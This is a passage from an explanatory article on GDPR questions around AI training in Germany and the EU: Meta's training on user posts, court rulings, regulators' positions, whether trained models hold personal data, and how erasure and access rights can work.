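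Under Specht-Riemenschneider's approach, Meta would have to ask Anna for specific consent to use her old posts, and the photo would stay out of the training data if she did nothing. This would also protect Jonas, but only as long as Anna did not consent. Her consent would not cover him, so Meta would still need a legal basis for his data and an Article 9 exception for the information about his health. Specht-Riemenschneider did not explain at re:publica how to solve this problem, although her authority had asked in its report whether Meta informed people who appear in others' posts.

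Suppose Anna changes her mind in July 2025, after Meta has used the photo. Under the opt-out, her objection affects only future training. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave such data out of later training runs, and the judges expected the information to fade from the model over time. Consent would give Anna little more at this point, because under Article 7 of the GDPR withdrawing it would not make the earlier processing unlawful, and the photo would be just as hard to remove from the model.

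### Hamburg, Schleswig and Dublin

Hamburg's commissioner came closest to stopping Meta. Article 66 of the GDPR allows a national authority to impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months if the matter is urgent, even when another country's regulator is in charge. According to Pesch's sources, the commissioner announced at the Cologne hearing that he would start such a procedure. He dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the need for a consistent European position and the court's judgment, in which the judges had counted the absence of an Irish ban in Meta's favour. Moos (2025), in *Update Datenschutz*, also attributes the decision to the court's reasoning.

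A Dutch foundation, SOMI, also applied for an injunction on 27 June, a month after the training had started. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected the application on 12 August for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited until the training was under way. SOMI argued that it had learned important details only through the Cologne hearing, but the court considered the April announcement clear enough. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

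The judges were less reassured by Meta's safeguards than their colleagues in Cologne. They thought Meta had by no means ruled out data about children, people without accounts and sensitive matters ending up in the training set or the model.

Pesch criticises the finding on urgency because an ongoing violation differs from a planned one. The court's approach also means that consumer organisations have to sue before the training starts, when they know least about it, because a court may find that they are too late if they wait.

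The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled LinkedIn much as it handled Meta. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to train generative AI on its members' data, and the DPC identified risks and made recommendations before the planned start in November, according to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). The DPC treated X more strictly. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a formal inquiry, announced in the second quarter of 2025, into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. The inquiry concerns the Grok models and examines whether the processing was lawful and transparent, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

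The same summary reports that the regulator required Meta and LinkedIn to improve transparency, data minimisation and the protection of minors, but had not approved their processing or found it compliant. The annual report appeared on 30 June 2026, more than a year after Meta began training.

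## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Meta had already trained on millions of posts by the time the Irish DPC published that annual report. People's remaining rights depend on whether the finished model contains personal data. If it does, anyone who stores or runs it needs a legal basis and has to answer requests for access and erasure. Otherwise, the GDPR no longer covers the model, though it still covers any personal data that users type into a chatbot.

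### From text to weights and back

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are usually smaller than a word, and replaces each with a number. The *Diskussionspapier*, published in July 2024 by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the invented example "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller lied."), which a typical program splits into eight tokens, including "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller" and the full stop. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that captures how the token relates to others.

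During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a program adjusts the weights to make the right one more likely. In many contexts, "ller" (as in "Müller") then becomes a more probable continuation of "Mü" than "he" (as in "Mühe", "effort"). The finished model consists of billions of weights, so nobody can open it and find an entry for Mia Müller.

But the weights can preserve a particular text, which is called memorisation. If hundreds of web pages contain the same sentence with Mia Müller's address, training may make each token so probable that the model completes the sentence when someone types the beginning. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, a set of slides by two members of Specht-Riemenschneider's staff, also count paraphrases as memorisation. They note that Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens,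 and consider it very difficult to remove every reference to a person from so much text.

Researchers have several ways to look for memorised data. They can ask the model for someone's details, or infer from its behaviour whether a text was in the training set (a "membership inference attack"). They can also estimate how likely the model is to reproduce a text within a certain number of attempts. Suppose a prompt produces Mia Müller's phone number once in a hundred attempts on average, and the attempts are independent. The probability that a hundred attempts produce it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A test that runs the prompt once would probably miss the number, even though someone could extract it by using a script to repeat the prompt.

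### The board's test and the Hamburg thesis

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal that data. Some models, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, can never be anonymous.

For other models, the authority has to check whether the developer has provided enough evidence that nobody can extract personal data about people in the training set by reasonable means, and that the model's answers do not relate to those people. The board wants the likelihood of such extraction, and of such answers, to be insignificant. It considers the means available to outsiders as well as the developer, and includes personal data that a user obtains by accident.

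Five months earlier, the HmbBfDI had argued that language models store no personal data. It concluded that keeping a model on a server was not "processing", and that nobody could demand access to the model's contents or their erasure. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The authority's explanation was that these identify a person or convey information about one. It argued that the token "ller" does neither, and that its connection with "Mü" is information about language, not about Mia Müller. The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the complete training data from a model.

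Under the court's case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The authority also argued that this might rule out attacks on language models. It mentioned an experiment in which researchers spent only 200 dollars on queries, but pointed out that they had needed 25 million queries, considerable expertise and nine terabytes of data to compare the results with.

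The argument about tokens is weak. A text about Mia Müller contains information about her even though its individual characters do not. The EDPB likewise holds that information can relate to a person even if software first has to extract it from an encoded form. The argument about effort is better because it addresses the likelihood of extraction, which the EDPB also considers. But that likelihood can change with every new attack, and a neighbour who already knows Mia Müller's address can recognise it without nine terabytes of data.

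Hamburg has since dropped the thesis. In HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the authority writes that the EDPB's opinion "replaces" the thesis. The commissioner had already explicitly abandoned it at the Cologne hearing on Meta in May 2025, according to two independent sources cited in Pesch's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*. But in practice, the HmbBfDI still concentrates on the filters and other safeguards around a model, where the 2024 paper also located the risk.

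### Thirty answers to her consultation

Specht-Riemenschneider held a public consultation on whether trained models contain personal data from 10 July to 31 August 2025. "I want to avoid unrealistic and unclear regulations", she said in the press release (BfDI 2025), adding that she relied on providers and researchers to help her do so.

Her authority asked respondents seven specific questions and an open one. The specific questions covered when a model could count as anonymous, how to prevent memorisation, how likely extraction was, how much personal data known models had memorised, how to measure this, and how respondents handled requests for access, correction or erasure. The authority also asked whether every prompt processes the personal data represented in the weights, even when the answer mentions no one. If so, a company whose employee asks a non-anonymous model for a cake recipe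 needs a legal basis for processing strangers' data.

Her staff evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from companies and business associations. Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results in January 2026:

| Question | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Can a language model be anonymous? | Depends on the risk: two thirds; always: one sixth; never: one sixth |
| How high is the risk of extraction? | Real or high: 37%; low: 27%; reduced by safeguards: 16%; varies: 11%; extracted data are not personal data: 9% |
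| How can people exercise their rights? | Measures at system level, such as output filters: 76%; impossible to tell who is affected: 16%; removal from the model: 4%; changes to the law: 4% |

These figures count opinions and do not measure risk. If all 30 respondents answered the question about anonymity, one sixth is only five responses. An association that speaks for hundreds of companies counts as much as a private individual, and the respondents were not selected to be representative. The staff also noted that the answer "always anonymous" contradicts Opinion 28/2024. At least one public body nevertheless gave that answer, while another said it treats language models as non-anonymous in principle.

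Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, compares a model to a calculator rather than a database, because it works by internal rules without looking anything up. It considers the risk of extraction very low under realistic conditions and thinks that models mostly reproduce widely known facts about public figures. Its best argument is that the GDPR requires accountability, not an absolute guarantee, so a company that tests its model for leaks, documents the risks and restricts access should still be able to treat the model as anonymous despite a theoretical residual risk. Bitkom would also apply a lower threshold to models that only authorised staff can use.

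However, Bitkom's estimate covers only malicious extraction, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The EDPB's test also covers cases where a user asks an innocent question and receives someone's private details.

D64, an association for progressive digital policy, thinks it almost impossible for a model with an unlimited number of users to be anonymous. Its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) argues that the information in a model would not cohere without personal data, and that a model lacking the fact that Angela Merkel was chancellor would be of little use. D64 therefore wants to apply the GDPR to language models and look for workable solutions instead of denying that the law applies. It is especially worried about developers publishing a model's weights, because developers cannot recall the copies if someone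 later finds a leak.

D64 argued that the risk of extracting personal data from a model is very high. As evidence, it asked Claude Opus 4.1 who Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider was and got an answer even with web search turned off. This shows that a model can contain personal data, but she was a federal commissioner with a public biography, so the test does not refute Bitkom's claim that the problem mainly affects prominent people.

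Pesch, the law professor who criticised the Cologne judgment, classifies publicly available general-purpose models as personal data. She considers it highly probable or even certain that someone will identify at least some people from them, since researchers constantly try to extract personal data and succeed. But she accepts that a model can be anonymous if extraction is technically possible but sufficiently unlikely in practice. For example, a transcription feature in a messaging app is much less likely to reveal training data than a public chatbot.

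She also thinks a company that uses an existing model for a specific task usually adds little risk for the people in the model's original training data. If the company trains it further on its own files, the risk to the people in those files matters more. In either case, Pesch wants providers and users to produce research on the risks of their own systems, because the GDPR places the burden of proof on them. This approach fits the board's test better than a blanket yes or no, although it leaves small companies dependent on evidence that only the model's developer can supply.

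### Access, correction and erasure

Suppose Mia Müller asks a provider what its model contains about her. The provider cannot look her up in the weights, and asking the model is unreliable because its answer may be false. Correcting a single fact is also difficult. The HmbBfDI cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic adjusted a model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then steered every answer towards the bridge.

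The respondents described three approaches to erasure. The provider can delete Mia Müller's data from the training set and retrain the model, which is the most effective method but very expensive. It can try "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of certain data from an existing model. Or it can filter the output. Some respondents described filters as treating symptoms, but they saw no other practical option at present.

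One respondent used Mickey Mouse to explain a conceptual problem with unlearning. Even if a developer removes every official picture of him, the model may still retain information about him from copies and references. Pesch disputes providers' claims that removal is impossible, saying it is usually just laborious. But she warns that removing one person's data can make other people's remaining data easier to extract.

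Filters do not amount to erasure under Article 17 because the data remain available to the model, according to *Datenschutzrechtliche Anforderungen an den Einsatz von KI*, a leaflet from Bavaria's media regulator, the BLM. The BLM accepts that filters can still help to protect people. The measure that 76 percent favoured is therefore a substitute for the statutory right to erasure. Blocking certain names also has the drawback of requiring a list of the people who wanted to be forgotten.

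D64 would go further and require providers to give people copies of the passages about them in the training data, say how often they had used those passages, exclude them from future training, and stop the model from saying anything about those people, true or false. Bitkom objects to a related demand that companies work out how much personal data a model has memorised. To do this, companies would have to index the training data by person, which Bitkom considers more intrusive than the training itself. D64's right of access would raise the same problem unless providers searched only for people who asked.

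### Her guide for federal bodies

In the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), Specht-Riemenschneider calls the trade-off between the benefits of AI and the foundations of data protection the great question of our time. She says in the opening interview that principles such as transparency and purpose limitation date from a time when data processing was fundamentally different, but that she did not want to treat a useful technology as disreputable in itself.

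In the interview, she says the consultation produced solutions for legal bases and people's rights. She claims less in the chapter on AI, where she describes the findings as the basis for her further thinking about memorised data.

Specht-Riemenschneider published a 46-page guide for federal bodies in December 2025. She wanted it "to contribute to legal certainty" for the authorities she supervised, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*. The guide recommends removing names, phone numbers and tax numbers from training data as far as possible, replacing identifying details with pseudonyms, and filtering the finished system's output. It also suggests differential privacy, a technique that adds calculated noise so that no individual's data noticeably affect the result.

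The law firm Loschelder's *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026) adds that federal bodies should regularly simulate attacks on their systems and use smaller models where possible, because these are less likely to memorise data unintentionally. The firm also recommends the BfDI's guide to companies.

Much of this advice helps only organisations that train or adapt a model themselves. An agency that buys access to a finished model cannot clean the training data, but it can choose a smaller model, test it and restrict who uses it. Bitkom says that developers cannot yet apply differential privacy to the training of very large models, and D64 says that commercial providers avoid it because it makes their models worse.

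Her authority also advised on individual projects, including a language model that the Federal Employment Agency wanted to use to draft replies to general enquiries from the public. The BfDI reports that its staff examined the model and discussed the legal basis for training and the anonymisation of the data.

### Does unlawful training taint the model?

In her keynote at the 2025 Data Protection Congress, Specht-Riemenschneider rejected the strictest response to unlawful training, which is to prohibit every later use of the model. She called this the "absolute infection thesis". Once a model is anonymous, she said, "the unlawful training no longer has any consequences for later use" (heise online's translation). Until then, the system would have to be sealed off.

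Her position on anonymous models matches Opinion 28/2024, in which the board considers a developer that trains a model unlawfully, makes it anonymous and then uses it. The HmbBfDI explains that the GDPR does not apply to the use of that model as long as it remains anonymous. The training is still unlawful, and an authority can still fine the developer for it, although letting the developer keep a valuable product made with data it had no right to use could be seen as a reward. Banning the model as well would do little for the people whose data was used, because the model can no longer reveal anything about them.

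For models that are not anonymous, Specht-Riemenschneider's answer seems stricter than the EDPB's. According to the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), the EDPB calls for a balancing of interests that takes safeguards into account, whether the developer or someone else uses the model. It does not require anyone to seal off the system in every case. In its 2024 thesis, the Hamburg authority was more lenient than both, because it thought that unlawful training never affected the lawfulness of later use.

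The definition of anonymity also determines which models qualify for the exemption in Specht-Riemenschneider's rule. If Pesch is right about publicly available general-purpose models, few of them would currently qualify.

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency wants to use a language model to summarise letters from the public. The developer scraped a debt-advice forum without a legal basis, as a court has confirmed. One of the posts is by Mia Müller, who described her debts under her real name.

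In Specht-Riemenschneider's view and the board's, the agency may use the model if it is anonymous. It needs a legal basis for entering the letters, but not for the forum posts. Mia Müller can complain about the developer, but she has no claim against the agency over the model. The agency still has to follow the research, because the model will no longer be anonymous if a new attack makes her post extractable.

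If the model is not anonymous, the infection thesis would prohibit its use, whereas the old Hamburg thesis would have allowed it. Under the opinion, the agency must check where the model came from and whether an authority or court has found its training unlawful. The HmbBfDI doubts that users of large language models can fully investigate the training data, but in this case the agency only needs to consult the judgment. Bavaria's data protection commissioner, the BayLfD, likewise expects public bodies to make an "appropriate assessment" and reduce the risks where necessary.

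Article 6 of the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks, so the agency cannot copy a company's balancing test. It would need another legal basis, usually its public task. Safeguards still matter. When the HmbBfDI audited LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's administration, it applied Opinion 28/2024 and considered the possibility that the underlying model had been trained unlawfully. In October 2025 it concluded that filters and built-in instructions sufficiently limited the risk of extraction, partly because only a limited group of staff could use the system. Staff may not enter sensitive data or data about minors.

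Specht-Riemenschneider would have required the agency to seal off the system, but her reported remarks do not define "seal off". If she meant that nobody may use the model, the agency has to wait or choose another model. If she meant that nobody outside may reach the personal data in it, an internal system like LLMoin might be enough.

Mia Müller could ask the agency to erase her data. Hamburg handles such requests with a "denylist" that blocks information about the people on it, and the agency could do the same. But the model's weights would still reflect her post, and only the developer could retrain the model without it.
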